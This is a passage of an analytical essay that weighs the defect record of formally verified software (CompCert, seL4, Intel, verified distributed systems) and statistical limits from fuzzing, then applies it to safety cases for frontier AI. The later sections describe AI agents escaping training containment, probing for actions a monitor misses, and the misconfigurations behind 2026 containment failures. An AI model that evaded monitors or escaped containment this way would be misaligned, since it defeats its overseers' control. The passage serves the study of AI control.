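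So dropping the coverage tests probably let a few bugs through, while the proofs kept out more than those tests would have. How many more is unknown, since Kaivola and colleagues don't give counts for the other clusters. Three bugs would mean a great deal compared with thirty, but little compared with four.

This cluster also had advantages over the others. Symbolic simulation works well on self-contained arithmetic circuits and less well on logic with a lot of feedback, which is more common elsewhere in a processor. Intel had been verifying arithmetic for about ten years and could reuse proofs and methods from earlier designs. The verifiers reported the results themselves, although their employer had strong reasons to count bugs in silicon accurately. A comparison with the same cluster in an earlier processor, where it was tested in the usual way, would have removed some of these differences.

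Intel kept using formal verification, which became standard for the execution clusters of nearly all its Core processors. The proofs covered whether results were correct, but not whether one program could learn another's data. After researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks that extract secrets from processors working as designed, Intel paid more attention to such leaks. In *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation*, Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021) adapted the existing proof tools to look for these leaks and found previously unknown potential ones in the execution cluster.

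## What defect-density comparisons can and cannot show

The table lists the systems described so far, where people found defects in them, and what kind of defects they probably were. The last column shows whether anyone searched the verified part for defects as thoroughly as the rest.

| System | Where the known defects were | Likely kind | Equal search of the verified part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert | Front end, instruction printer, processor models | Mostly surviving, some introduced | Yes, Csmith concentrated on it |
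| IronFleet, Verdi, Chapar | 11 in shims, 5 in specifications and tools | About 10 surviving, 6 introduced | Yes, but only by one research team |
| FSCQ | Layer between Haskell and C | Surviving or introduced | No, only 300 short tests |
| HACL* | C stubs, two specification errors | Mostly surviving | Partly, through review and heavy use |
| libcrux and hpke-rs | 9 in unverified code, 4 in specifications and proofs | 9 surviving or neglected, 4 introduced | Unclear |
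| lean-zip | Archive parser, Lean runtime | Surviving, though the runtime bug is arguable | For memory errors only |
| seL4 since release | Unverified configurations, hardware assumptions | Mostly surviving | Unclear |
| Cedar | 4 in the validator, 21 in various parts | Ordinary defects that the work removed | Random tests covered the whole product |
| CDIS | Everywhere, but fewer per line in formal code after delivery | Unknown | No, the tests differed |
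| Paris metro line 14 | None reported in the proved code | None reported | Yes, in tests and long use |
| Intel Core i7 execution cluster | 5 bugs that the proofs missed | Up to 4 neglected | Yes, once Intel had real chips |

In most of these systems, the known defects were outside the code that had a checked proof. Most were mistakes that programmers also make in projects without proofs, such as a missing check or a wrong byte order.

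Verified software can still have defects. Verdi's stack overflow happened in code generated from a verified source, libcrux's false lemma was in a module listed as verified, and seL4's missing cache check affected a configuration with a proof. At Intel, up to four bugs may have been missed because engineers dropped tests in favor of proofs.

### Sixteen bugs in 108,000 lines

People often summarize such a record as a defect density, the number of known defects divided by the size of the code. Fonseca and colleagues give the size of every distributed system they examined. The three verified systems had 16 bugs in 108,000 lines, or 0.15 per thousand lines. The four unverified systems had 555 bugs in 812,000 lines, or 0.68 per thousand. By this measure, the unverified systems had 4.6 times as many known bugs per line. The researchers reject this comparison, and the figures for the individual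 systems show one reason why.

| System | Proof? | Lines | Bugs | Bugs per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | Yes | 34,000 | 4 | 0.12 |
| Verdi | Yes | 54,000 | 8 | 0.15 |
| Chapar | Yes | 20,000 | 4 | 0.20 |
| etcd | No | 269,000 | 65 | 0.24 |
| ZooKeeper | No | 142,000 | 80 | 0.56 |
| LogCabin | No | 27,000 | 23 | 0.85 |
| Cassandra | No | 374,000 | 387 | 1.03 |

Cassandra has 4.3 times the defect density of etcd, although neither has a proof. This difference is almost as large as the one between the verified and unverified groups. Etcd's defect density is only slightly higher than Chapar's.

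The line counts also measure different things, because those for the verified systems include proofs, which never run. A longer proof would therefore lower a program's defect density without removing any bugs. If fewer than about 23,400 of the 108,000 lines (22%) belong to the running programs, the verified systems have a higher defect density than the unverified ones.

The bug counts have similar problems, even apart from differences in how people searched for bugs. Five of the 16 bugs are evidence defects, and 390 of the 555 were in storage and management tools, which the verified prototypes mostly lacked. Leaving out those 390 bugs but keeping all the lines gives 0.20 bugs per thousand lines, close to the verified systems' 0.15. That figure is also wrong, because the storage and management code should be left out of the line count too, but it shows how much the result depends on what is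 counted.

The choice of search tool can change a count even more. Yang and colleagues ran Csmith and four older program generators for a week on identical machines, testing the same versions of GCC and LLVM. Csmith found 86 distinct crash errors, while the others each found between 9 and 33. A defect density based only on the weakest generator's results would have been about a tenth of the one based on Csmith's, for the same compilers.

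### When a high density is good news

Researchers criticized defect density long before anyone applied it to verified systems. In *A Critique of Software Defect Prediction Models* (1999), Fenton and Neil reviewed models that predict the number of defects in a program before its release, mostly from its size and complexity. They found serious statistical problems and poor data in many of the studies. They also objected that nobody knew how defects (mistakes in a program) relate to failures (occasions when it goes wrong).

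These counts are hard to interpret without knowing how much testing was done. Fenton and Ohlsson wrote that if modules with many faults before release have few afterward, density before release "tells us worse than nothing about the quality of the module", because a high value probably reflects thorough testing. The blog post *Paper* (2009) quotes this passage and concludes that such figures can't be used to compare projects. *New Directions*, a page on Fenton's university website, makes the same point about modules that may have had all their faults "tested out of them", and names testing effort as the key missing information.

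seL4 is an extreme example. Its developers found 160 defects in 8,700 lines of C during early use and the proof, or 18 per thousand lines. That is about 18 times Cassandra's density, but it would be absurd to conclude that seL4 is the worse program, because the developers removed those defects.

Defect density after release is more relevant to users, but it depends on how much they use the software, as Hatton (2000) points out in a set of slides. Shape of Code's *Fault density* (2017) adds that most faults go unreported and that software with no reported faults has a density of zero. A program can therefore have a density of zero because nobody runs it.

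A low defect density may mean either a good product or a bad process, according to a 1988 engineering guide quoted in Bugayenko's lecture *Defects Density*. The guide recommends checking how well people inspected the software before concluding that it has few defects. The lecture also quotes an industry average of about 1 to 25 errors per thousand lines of delivered code. All seven distributed systems, including the unverified ones, are at or below the bottom of that range, so their bug lists are probably far from complete.

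### Twelve protocol bugs against none

Counting only protocol bugs avoids some of these problems. All seven systems implement a protocol or algorithm for keeping copies of data consistent, so the comparison doesn't depend on management tools or the length of a proof. Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs in the verified systems, but they found one each in LogCabin and ZooKeeper, two in etcd and eight in Cassandra.

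Suppose that proof makes no difference and that every system has an average of three known protocol bugs, like the four unverified ones. If bugs occur independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of none is e^(−m) when the average is m. Three systems would have nine bugs on average, so the probability of none is:

e^(−9) ≈ 0.0001, or about 1 in 8,000

But eight of the 12 bugs were in Cassandra. The other three systems had four bugs between them, so three verified systems would also have four on average. The probability of none is then:

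e^(−4) ≈ 0.02, or about 1 in 55

Other assumptions give other results:

| Assumption | Expected bugs in the verified systems | Probability of none |
|---|---|---|
| Every system has the same average | 9 | 0.0001 |
| Same, but without Cassandra | 4 | 0.02 |
| The average varies from system to system | 9 | 0.01 |
| Bugs increase with lines of code | 1.6 | 0.20 |

An average that varies between systems is more realistic than a single one. In a Poisson distribution the variance equals the mean, but the counts 1, 1, 2 and 8 have a mean of 3 and a variance of about 11. The negative binomial distribution, which allows for this much variation, gives about 0.01, although four systems are very few for estimating the variation. The assumption about lines of code is the least convincing, because a larger management tool doesn't give programmers more chances to get the protocol wrong.

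Another way to compare the systems is by whether they had any bugs, rather than how many. All four unverified systems had bugs, and none of the three verified ones did. If the three systems without bugs were a random selection from the seven, the probability that they would be exactly the three verified ones would be 1 in 35, or about 0.03.

So chance is an unlikely explanation on most assumptions, but the different ways of searching for bugs could still produce the result. Users and developers of the unverified systems reported bugs during a year of real use, while a few researchers read and tested the verified ones. Suppose the researchers could find only a fraction d of the bugs that a year of real use would have revealed. The expected number of bugs found then falls from 9 to 9d, and the probability of finding none is e^(−9d). If d is one third, the probability is 0.05. If d is one tenth,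 it is 0.41, so finding none would not be surprising. If Cassandra is excluded, d has to be at least three quarters for the probability to be as low as 0.05.

Nobody knows d. It was probably not tiny, because the same researchers found 11 bugs in the shims, although shim bugs may be easier to find. It could even be greater than 1, because the researchers concentrated on protocol bugs, which the developers of the older systems had had years to remove before the sample began. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the proofs helped, but it doesn't support a probability as low as 1 in 8,000.

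### A hundred million runs without a memory error

Fuzzing raises a similar question about a search that finds nothing. Suppose each test has a probability p of failing, independently of the others. The probability that n tests all pass is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives:

pn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, so p ≈ 3/n

If the failure rate p were larger than 3/n, at least one failure would appear in n tests more than 95% of the time. When n tests produce no failures, statisticians therefore use 3/n as an upper limit on p with 95% confidence. They call this the rule of three.

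The fuzzers in the kirancodes experiment ran lean-zip 105,823,818 times. Dividing 3 by that number gives a limit of about 3 failures per 100 million runs. The limit applies only to memory errors in the Lean application code, since the fuzzers found four inputs that crashed the program. It also combines runs from six parts of the library. If the runs were divided equally, each part had about 17.6 million runs and a limit of 1.7 failures per 10 million.

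The limit also holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. In *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, Thomas (2015) calls this a hidden assumption in most reliability figures and says it is hard to justify much confidence in it. Wayne's addition function, which fails for one pair of 16-bit numbers, 12976 and 14867, would have about a 98% chance of passing 105 million random tests, but it would fail every time a user added those two numbers.

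A low failure rate on random inputs is weak evidence of security, because attackers choose their inputs. The ZIP file that overflowed Lean's memory had a 64-bit size field in which every bit was 1. Random bits would produce that value about once in 18 quintillion attempts, but an attacker can set the field to it deliberately.

Guided fuzzing also breaks the assumption that tests are independent. AFL++, the fuzzer used on lean-zip, keeps inputs that reach new code and alters them to make more. Each new input therefore depends on earlier results, and the mix of inputs changes during the search. Thousands of slightly altered copies of one file may also test almost the same thing. Guided fuzzing usually finds bugs faster than random testing, but it doesn't sample from a fixed set of inputs to which a failure rate could apply. The figure of 3 in 100 million is best read as describing how long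 the fuzzers ran.

### Estimating what a fuzzer has missed

In *Assurance in Software Testing*, Böhme (2018) asks what assurance testing provides when it finds no failures, and when it is safe to stop. His answer in *STADS* (2018) borrows from ecology, where biologists can estimate how many species remain undiscovered from the number they have seen only once. In fuzzing, a "species" can be a path through the program, the sequence of steps it takes on a particular input.

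The key quantity is the discovery probability U, the probability that the next input reveals a new species. A standard estimate, named after Good and Turing, is:

U ≈ (number of species seen exactly once) / (number of inputs)

If a fuzzer has tried a million inputs and seen 20 paths exactly once, U is about 20 in a million. Böhme treats U as an upper limit on the probability that the next input reveals a new vulnerability. In one search in *STADS*, a simpler estimate was about 2 in 100 million after 100 hours. That estimate could change by orders of magnitude within seconds, and smoothing made it too high.

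The limit holds only if every new failure counts as a new species, which may not be true when the species are paths through the code. Lean's runtime follows the same path to add 24 to an array's size whether the array has 100 bytes or 2⁶⁴ − 1, but the addition overflows at the larger size. A fuzzer could run that step millions of times with ordinary sizes, find no new path there and still miss the overflow.

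Line coverage, the share of a program's lines that tests have run, can be even more misleading. Yang and colleagues added 10,000 random programs from Csmith to GCC's own tests, and line coverage rose only from 75.13% to 75.58%. For LLVM's C compiler it rose from 74.54% to 74.69%. Yet Csmith had found 281 bugs in the two compilers, many more than these small increases would suggest. Yang and colleagues suspect that a finer measure, such as path coverage, would have shown a larger difference.

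Researchers are still working out how far to trust such estimates. Nobody can calculate exactly how much of a real program is reachable, so the estimates usually can't be checked against a known answer. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes testing the estimators on artificial programs for which the answer is known, and changing the unit of sampling to see whether the estimates stay the same.

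*Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025) applies statistics to a different kind of failure, large differences in the resources a program uses on different inputs. A fuzzer measures these differences, and the method uses extreme value theory, the mathematics of rare maxima, to estimate the largest one not yet found. It could be useful for finding timing leaks in cryptographic libraries such as HACL*.

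### One fault or three thousand

All these counts weight defects equally, but some defects cause far more failures than others. Hatton shows a chart of data Adams collected in 1984, which groups faults by the average time before they cause a failure, from 1.6 years to 5,000 years. One fault in the 1.6-year group causes as many failures as about 3,000 faults in the 5,000-year group. A team could remove hundreds of the 5,000-year faults without users noticing any difference. This is why Fenton and Neil, quoted by Bugayenko, warn against treating fault densities as failure rates.

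*A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs* measured the effect of real bugs in LLVM. The researchers took 45 bugs that had made the compiler produce wrong code, 27 found by fuzzers and 18 by users or a verification tool. They compiled 309 Debian packages, containing more than 10 million lines of code, with and without each bug. The study reports that almost half of the fuzzer-found bugs changed at least one compiled program, but that they caused only two test failures in total. The other 18 bugs caused one test failure.

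Most of the 202 bugs that Csmith found in LLVM may therefore have had little effect on everyday software, and the same may be true of many bugs that CompCert's proof prevented. But ordinary test suites can miss rare failures, and a compiler for aircraft software has to be more reliable than one for desktop programs. The bugs that remained in the verified systems were few but often severe. Fonseca and colleagues found that nine of the 11 shim bugs made servers crash or hang.

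The amount of use matters as well as the number of faults. Suppose people use a program steadily, and its developers repair each fault the first time it causes a failure. A fault that causes λ failures a year is still there after T years with probability e^(−λT), so on average it contributes λe^(−λT) failures a year. This is largest when λ = 1/T, where it equals 1/(eT). A program released with N faults therefore has an expected failure rate of at most:

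N / (eT)

For a program with 100 faults at release and ten years of use, the upper limit is 3.7 failures a year. For a program with 10 faults and six months of use, it is 7.4. The first program's limit is lower because users have had longer to expose its frequent failures. A mature unverified product may therefore be more reliable than a new verified prototype, even if the prototype started with far fewer faults.

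### Selection and equal money

Developers tend to verify small components with precise specifications, such as a kernel or an encryption routine, and the people who do this work are often experts. These components might have had few defects even without a proof. Praxis, for example, gave the formally designed modules of CDIS to its best developers.

CompCert's simpler design may also help explain its good results, but simplicity alone does not guarantee few bugs. Yang and colleagues found that TCC, a small C compiler that does not optimize across statements, was much buggier than the more widely used compilers.

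There is also no reliable way to correct for size. Bugayenko quotes a 1984 study in which larger modules had fewer errors for their size, and a later study of four large programs also found that smaller classes had more problems for their size. If this is generally true, comparing densities is unfair to small verified components. But *New Directions* describes a case study that found no evidence that size affects defect density in either direction.

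The most important missing comparison is with a team that spends the same money on testing. Yang and colleagues, who used Csmith to test compilers, estimate that each bug they found cost less than $1,000, including salaries and machines. The seL4 team spent two or three person-weeks of proof work on each defect removed from the design or the C code, which would normally cost several times as much. These figures don't make testing the better investment, because the compilers had hundreds of bugs that were still easy to find. Each further bug in a small kernel would probably have cost more to find.

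Intel's execution cluster comes closest to a comparison at equal cost, because the team that verified it was not much larger than a normal testing team. The British Aerospace trial had two teams, but the one that used formal specification did extra work. A better experiment would give two teams the same requirements and budget, with one spending it on proof and the other on tests. Outsiders would then search both programs for defects, using the same tools for the same length of time. The experiment would be expensive, and it would need more than one pair of teams, because a single good engineer could decide the result.

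### The same random programs for every compiler

Random testing of compilers avoids several of these problems. Yang and colleagues compiled and ran the same one million Csmith programs with each of 21 versions of GCC and LLVM, so differences in search effort can't explain the results.

| Compiler version | Wrong code per million programs |
|---|---|
| LLVM 2.4 | 75,420 |
| LLVM 2.8 | 2 |
| GCC 4.4.0 | 103 |
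| GCC 4.5.0 | 54 |

These figures are failure rates, not bug counts, so one common bug may account for most of a high rate. LLVM 2.8 shows that a compiler can do very well on such a test without a proof. Its developers had fixed many of the bugs that Csmith found, so its low rate may partly reflect fixes aimed at this kind of program.

Counting distinct bugs can also mislead, because a compiler with more internal checks can appear to have more bugs. Crash errors are easiest to tell apart when the compiler stops at one of these checks, and LLVM has about one per 100 lines, compared with one per 250 in GCC. When a compiler produced wrong code, Yang and colleagues had no automatic way to match failures to bugs, so they could report only failure rates.

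CompCert was not part of the million-program experiment, but the researchers tested it with the same generator. Csmith makes its random choices without using the results of earlier tests, so the rule of three suits it much better than it suits lean-zip's fuzzers. The researchers give the computing time spent on CompCert, about six CPU-years, but not the number of programs. A rough estimate is still possible:

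1. The million-program experiment involved 105 million compilations, since each of the 21 versions compiled every program at five optimization levels.
2. It took about 1.5 weeks on 20 machines with four processor cores each, or 2.3 years of work for a single core.
3. At that speed, one core could do about 46 million compilations a year. If each program needs five compilations to compare the results, that is about 9 million programs.
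4. If CompCert's development version passed 9 million programs without an error, the rule of three puts its wrong-code rate below about 1 in 3 million.

This assumes that only one of the six CPU-years went to testing the version in which Csmith found no errors. The rate was 1 in 500,000 (2 in a million) for LLVM 2.8 and about 1 in 18,500 for GCC 4.5.0. A test of one million programs would have been too small to distinguish CompCert from LLVM 2.8, because even finding no errors would only have shown that CompCert's rate was below 3 in a million.

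Yang and colleagues found 49 middle-end bugs in GCC and 75 in LLVM, but none in CompCert. The exact counts would change if all three compilers had been tested equally, but CompCert was tested for six CPU-years, so too little testing is unlikely to explain why they found no middle-end bugs in it.

Researchers could make a similar comparison for distributed systems, using Verdi's verified implementation of Raft and LogCabin's unverified one. In principle, the fuzzer that Fonseca and colleagues built could test both with the same faults for the same number of hours. This would largely remove the uncertainty about d, although the systems would still differ in their features and developers.

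## What the record implies for a proven claim in an AI safety case

An engineer can't work out from counts of past defects how likely a particular verified component is to fail. Anyone who relies on the component still has to judge that likelihood, often in a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) discusses how to write them for frontier AI systems, the most capable ones.

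### How a safety case is built

The author of a safety case starts with one broad claim and divides it into smaller ones until each is narrow enough for evidence to support it. Suppose a company trains an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. The company wants to claim that the agent can't reach the internet during training. Its safety case might contain these claims:

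| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| No program can use the network card without the kernel's permission | Machine-checked proof |
| The configuration gives the agent's programs no such permission | Automatic check and review |
| Programs that do have permission pass nothing on for the agent | Code review and attempted break-ins |
| The hardware behaves as the proof assumes | Manufacturer's tests |
| If the agent gets out anyway, staff find out within minutes | Monitoring drills |

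The first claim rests on a formal proof, while the claims around it do not. The author also has to argue informally that the smaller claims add up to the broad one. For example, if an employee copies the agent's output to a connected computer, the agent could escape in a way that the first four claims don't rule out.

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers write structured safety documentation before starting or continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because AI models become complex in new ways at each level of capability.

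*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by Bu Shuqing (卜淑情) on a Chinese news site, describes OpenAI's procedure for reviewing a safety case. A second employee looks for flaws in the case and writes a dissent report, which the training team has to respond to. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, the company should be ready to pause every affected run.

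*How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, lists the technical safeguards as alignment training (teaching the model to act as intended), containment and monitoring. By November, OpenAI had started using safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company contains models with sandboxes, virtual machines and network barriers, and tests these by having its strongest models try to get out. Neither article describes a role for formal proof, although small isolation layers are the sort of software proof suits best.

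### What engineers can prove now

Most of what engineers can prove about an AI system concerns the ordinary software around the model, for example that seL4 keeps programs separate or that Cedar's forbidding rules override permitting ones. With Cedar, a company could forbid an agent's account from deleting backups, and a permitting rule added later by mistake wouldn't override this, as long as Cedar's unverified production code behaves like its Lean model.

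Engineers can also prove some properties of a small neural network. The usual one is local robustness, which means that no small change to a given input changes the network's decision. Take a network with two inputs, x and y, that approves a request when its score is positive:

- a = max(0, 2x − y)
- b = max(0, x + y − 1)
- score = a − b

Suppose x = 1 and y = 0.5, and each may change by up to 0.1. Then x is between 0.9 and 1.1, and y is between 0.4 and 0.6, so a is between 1.2 and 1.8, and b is between 0.3 and 0.7. The score is therefore at least 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5. These few lines of arithmetic prove that the network approves every request in this range, which contains infinitely many inputs.

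The calculation overestimates the range of possible scores. The lowest score that can actually occur is 0.7, because a and b can't take their worst values at the same time. In a network with many layers, such overestimates build up until the calculated range is too wide to prove anything, and more exact methods take much more computation. Delegation Risk Framework's *Formal Verification Limits for AI Systems*, an unsigned web page and so only a rough guide, puts the limit for verification at about a million neurons in specialized cases.

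A robustness proof shows that a model's decision is stable under small changes to the input, but the decision may still be wrong. Such proofs are also hard to apply to language, where a small change such as adding the word "not" should often change the answer.

### Adding up the ways a claim can fail

A containment claim that rests on a proof can fail for four reasons. The component may be faulty, the specification may miss something the company needs, the proof or its checker may be wrong, or the deployment may break one of the proof's assumptions. Since at least one of these must happen for the claim to fail:

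P(claim fails) ≤ P(component) + P(specification) + P(proof) + P(deployment)

This holds whether or not the four problems are independent. The true probability may be lower than the sum, because the sum double-counts cases where two problems occur together and includes flaws that never lead to an escape.

The next table uses invented numbers.

| Problem | Before the proof | After the proof |
|---|---|---|
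| The component is faulty | 1% | 0.0001% |
| The specification misses the need | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| The proof or its checker is wrong | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| The deployment breaks an assumption | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| Upper limit on failure | 1.5% | about 0.5% |

The proof makes the component 10,000 times less likely to be faulty, but it lowers the limit only to a third of what it was. Further work on the component would achieve almost nothing. Eliminating its remaining 0.0001% chance of a fault would lower the limit by only 1/1,250 as much as halving the chance of a deployment mistake. If the probabilities of the other three problems added up to 5% instead of 0.5%, the same proof would lower the limit only from 6% to about 5%.

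The 0.05% doesn't strictly belong in the first column, since a component without a proof can't have a wrong proof. Without it, the limit before the proof is 1.45%. The 0.05% is a risk that verification adds, like the defects it introduced in the software record, and in this example it is much smaller than the benefit.

*Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) lists the hazards to formal verification, considers how to counter each, and proposes relative weights for them. Nobody can look up the true weights, but the record suggests giving most of the weight to specifications and deployment. The proof checker should get more weight if an AI system wrote the proof.

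### The probability that a component is perfect

A proof either holds or it doesn't, but safety requirements are usually probabilities. In *Verification & Assurance*, Rushby gives the example of flight control, where the probability of failure may have to be below one in a billion per hour. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, connect the two by asking how likely a component is to be "perfect", meaning that it will never fail in a way that matters for safety, however long it runs.

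The idea came from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code was free of faults, so the system was allowed to fail on at most one in 1,000 demands (occasions when it has to act). The backup is hard-wired and simple enough that one might claim it has no design faults.

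Multiplying the failure rates of two such systems understates how often they fail together, because some demands are difficult for both. Suppose 1% of demands are difficult, and each system fails on a tenth of those and on no others. Each then fails on one demand in 1,000. If their failures were independent, they would fail together on one demand in a million. But on a difficult demand the chance that both fail is 1 in 100, so they fail together on one demand in 10,000, which is 100 times as often.

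Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by using a different number for the backup. Let p be the probability that the main system fails on a random demand, and q the probability that the backup is imperfect. A perfect backup never fails, so both systems can fail together only if the main one fails and the backup is imperfect. Whether the backup is imperfect doesn't depend on which demand arrives. This gives:

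P(both fail) ≤ p × q

With p at one in 1,000 and q at one in 100, both systems fail on at most one demand in 100,000.

An AI developer could copy this arrangement by having a complex AI monitor review an agent's actions while a small verified gate blocks a fixed list of them. Airplanes and some pacemakers already have simple backups of this kind. But the formula assumes random demands, and an agent trying to escape would look for actions the monitor misses. In the worst case it always finds one, so p rises to 1 and the limit becomes q. The probability that the gate is perfect doesn't depend on who chooses the inputs, so q is more useful against an attacker than a failure rate measured in random tests.

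### Evidence for a small probability of imperfection

Littlewood and Rushby suggest three kinds of evidence that q is small: a formal specification that assessors trust to capture the safety-critical properties, a proof that the implementation meets it, and tests without failures. Rushby's *What Does V&V Achieve?* (2010) adds experience with comparable software.

Tests help most if a faulty component would probably have failed them. Suppose an assessor gives a gate an even chance of being perfect and thinks that an imperfect one would fail about once in 1,000 runs. An imperfect gate would then have only about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 runs. If the gate passes them all, the assessor's probability that it is imperfect falls from 50% to:

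0.05 / (1 + 0.05) ≈ 5%

If the likely flaw appeared only once in a billion random runs, the same 3,000 tests would leave the probability at almost exactly 50%.

Comparable software is harder to use as evidence. Littlewood and Rushby suggest treating a component as a random draw from all the programs the same development process could have produced for the same problem. In principle, one could then count how many verified components turned out to be imperfect. CompCert, Verdi, Chapar, FSCQ and seL4 all had defects that could break something their users relied on, usually outside the proved code. Littlewood and Rushby count flaws anywhere in a component's design and implementation, so none of the five was perfect by their standard.

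An assessor who claims that a verified component has only a one in 1,000 chance of being imperfect needs more evidence than a proof. Still, the record doesn't show that most verified components are imperfect, because researchers tend to write about systems in which they found defects, and most of those systems were much larger than a gate with a fixed list.

The assessor may also be wrong about the probabilities. Rushby's slides describe a result by Littlewood and Povyakalo for a single component. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that the component has less than a one in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, and 95% confident that, if it is imperfect, it fails on fewer than one in 1,000 demands. The assessor can then be only 90% confident that the failure rate is below one in a million, because the two 5% doubts add up. The remaining 10% matters more than the one in a million, because in those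 cases either probability could be wrong by any amount.

An assessor who is wrong about one of two systems is often wrong about the other too. For example, an assessor who has misunderstood what an agent can do will probably overrate both the monitor and the gate. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, account for this dependence and replace perfection with "quasi-perfection", a failure rate too small to matter in practice. Popov (2021), in *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*, examines the assumptions behind these limits in more detail.

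### What carries over from verified software

The record gives an assessor good reason to trust a proof that someone has fully checked, so most of the time available for an AI safety case can go to what surrounds the proof. The past failures suggest some specific checks:

- Rerun the whole proof and list every statement that the checker accepted without one, since libcrux's build skipped some modules.
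- Give the tools a program that should fail, as Fonseca and colleagues recommend.
- Turn the proof's assumptions into automatic checks on the running system, as Intel did in its simulations.
- Attack the shim and the configuration directly.

Developers blamed misconfiguration for some of the containment failures of 2026, including one at OpenAI that Business Today describes in *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

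The record is less helpful about specifications. CompCert's theorem fits on one line because the C language already has a fairly precise definition, but nobody has a comparable definition of harm. Containment is somewhere in between. It is easy to specify that an agent's programs never write to another program's memory, but much harder to specify that the agent has no dangerous influence on the outside world, because people want to read its answers and act on them. A useful agent always has at least one permitted way to affect the world, and a proof about memory doesn't limit what it says through its answers.

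Most of the tests in the record were also not attacks, including those that used programs generated by Csmith and file operations generated by CrashMonkey. The main exception is the red team that attacked DARPA's quadcopter and helicopter, but it was a small group of people with limited time. A capable AI agent could read the source code, make thousands of attempts and learn from each one. A valid proof covers those attempts too, as long as its assumptions hold. It doesn't protect the unproved parts, so the record probably understates how often they would fail under attack.

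### The debate over provably safe AI

Some researchers want to use proof for much more than supporting one claim in a safety case. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that proof is the only route to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI at least as capable as people in most fields. In their view, even a superintelligent system "can't do what's provably impossible", and people can easily check a proof without trusting the system that wrote it.

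They don't propose to verify large neural networks, which they consider too messy. They suggest a different path:

1. AI systems discover useful knowledge and algorithms.
2. People, with help from AI, write specifications of what the resulting programs must do.
3. AI systems write ordinary programs that meet the specifications, together with proofs.
4. Secure hardware checks the proofs and refuses to run any program without one.

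Tegmark and Omohundro would extend this to physical machines, so that a drone would need a proof of safety to take off and a DNA synthesizer would need one to operate. They would start with more familiar problems, such as computer security, where they think it is easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials.

One of their own examples shows how much such a specification can miss. They write that for 15 years the code meant to prevent an unauthorized launch of American nuclear missiles was 00000000. A launch system with that code could satisfy the specification, because anyone who typed eight zeros would have valid credentials. The claim that no AI can prove a falsehood is true of mathematics, but a proof checker is a program and can have bugs, as the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture showed.

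*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes a broader family of approaches with three parts. A world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The world model can be incomplete, but it should cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where possible, err on the side of caution. The guarantee may be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation. Either way, it depends on the world model, much as seL4's proof depends on its model of the processor.

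Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that anyone can build good enough world models soon. His example is the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers used a verification tool to rule out certain faults in its software, but the tool guaranteed nothing about the landing. By his figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk, so perfect software would reduce failures from about 50 in 100 missions to about 40. As in the earlier failure sum, perfect software removes only the software failures, and here the failures from other causes are much more numerous.

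AI threats that involve people are even harder to model. Dickson argues that predicting exactly whether a new virus would harm someone would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Hatfield-Dodds raises a similar objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, saying that the biology alone would take something like a thousand years of progress. Dickson adds that even with a valid proof about a DNA synthesizer, a buyer would have no simple way to know that the proof describes their machine.

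These objections are strong against a proof that a machine can never cause harm, but weaker against more limited claims. Dickson says that most advocates expect to guarantee a failure rate of zero, but the definition by Dalrymple and colleagues also allows an upper limit on the probability of failure. A commenter on Dickson's essay pointed out that the proposals include narrower goals, such as a synthesizer that provably can't make certain pathogens. Engineers could pursue that goal without simulating a body, by specifying that the machine must reject any sequence on a fixed list and proving that its software does so. The proof would not cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list, or a customer who orders harmless fragments and later joins them. Biologists would have to find these gaps in the specification.

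Defenders have also replied that the lack of such proofs today is a poor guide to the future, because AI is rapidly getting better at mathematics. AI-written proofs have since become much cheaper and longer, which supports this reply. But Dickson had already accepted that AI would probably help with proving. His doubts were about modeling the world and specifying what people want. In the AI projects that verified compression code, people still had to decide what to prove.

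Other critics think a general proof of safety is impossible in principle. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts anyone could prove in advance that a realistic AGI would keep to its original goal. He also points out that such a proof would depend on current physics, which may be wrong. For a containment claim, the more immediate problem is behavior that known physics allows but the formal model leaves out, such as the timing differences that the Spectre attack exploited.

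The two sides agree more about the software around an AI system. Dickson expects code verification to be worthwhile for powerful AI systems and for the power plants and water treatment facilities they may run. Hatfield-Dodds also favors using AI to build verified software, but not as a substitute for other work on AI safety. He thinks developers who built only verified software, instead of generally capable AI, could not compete.
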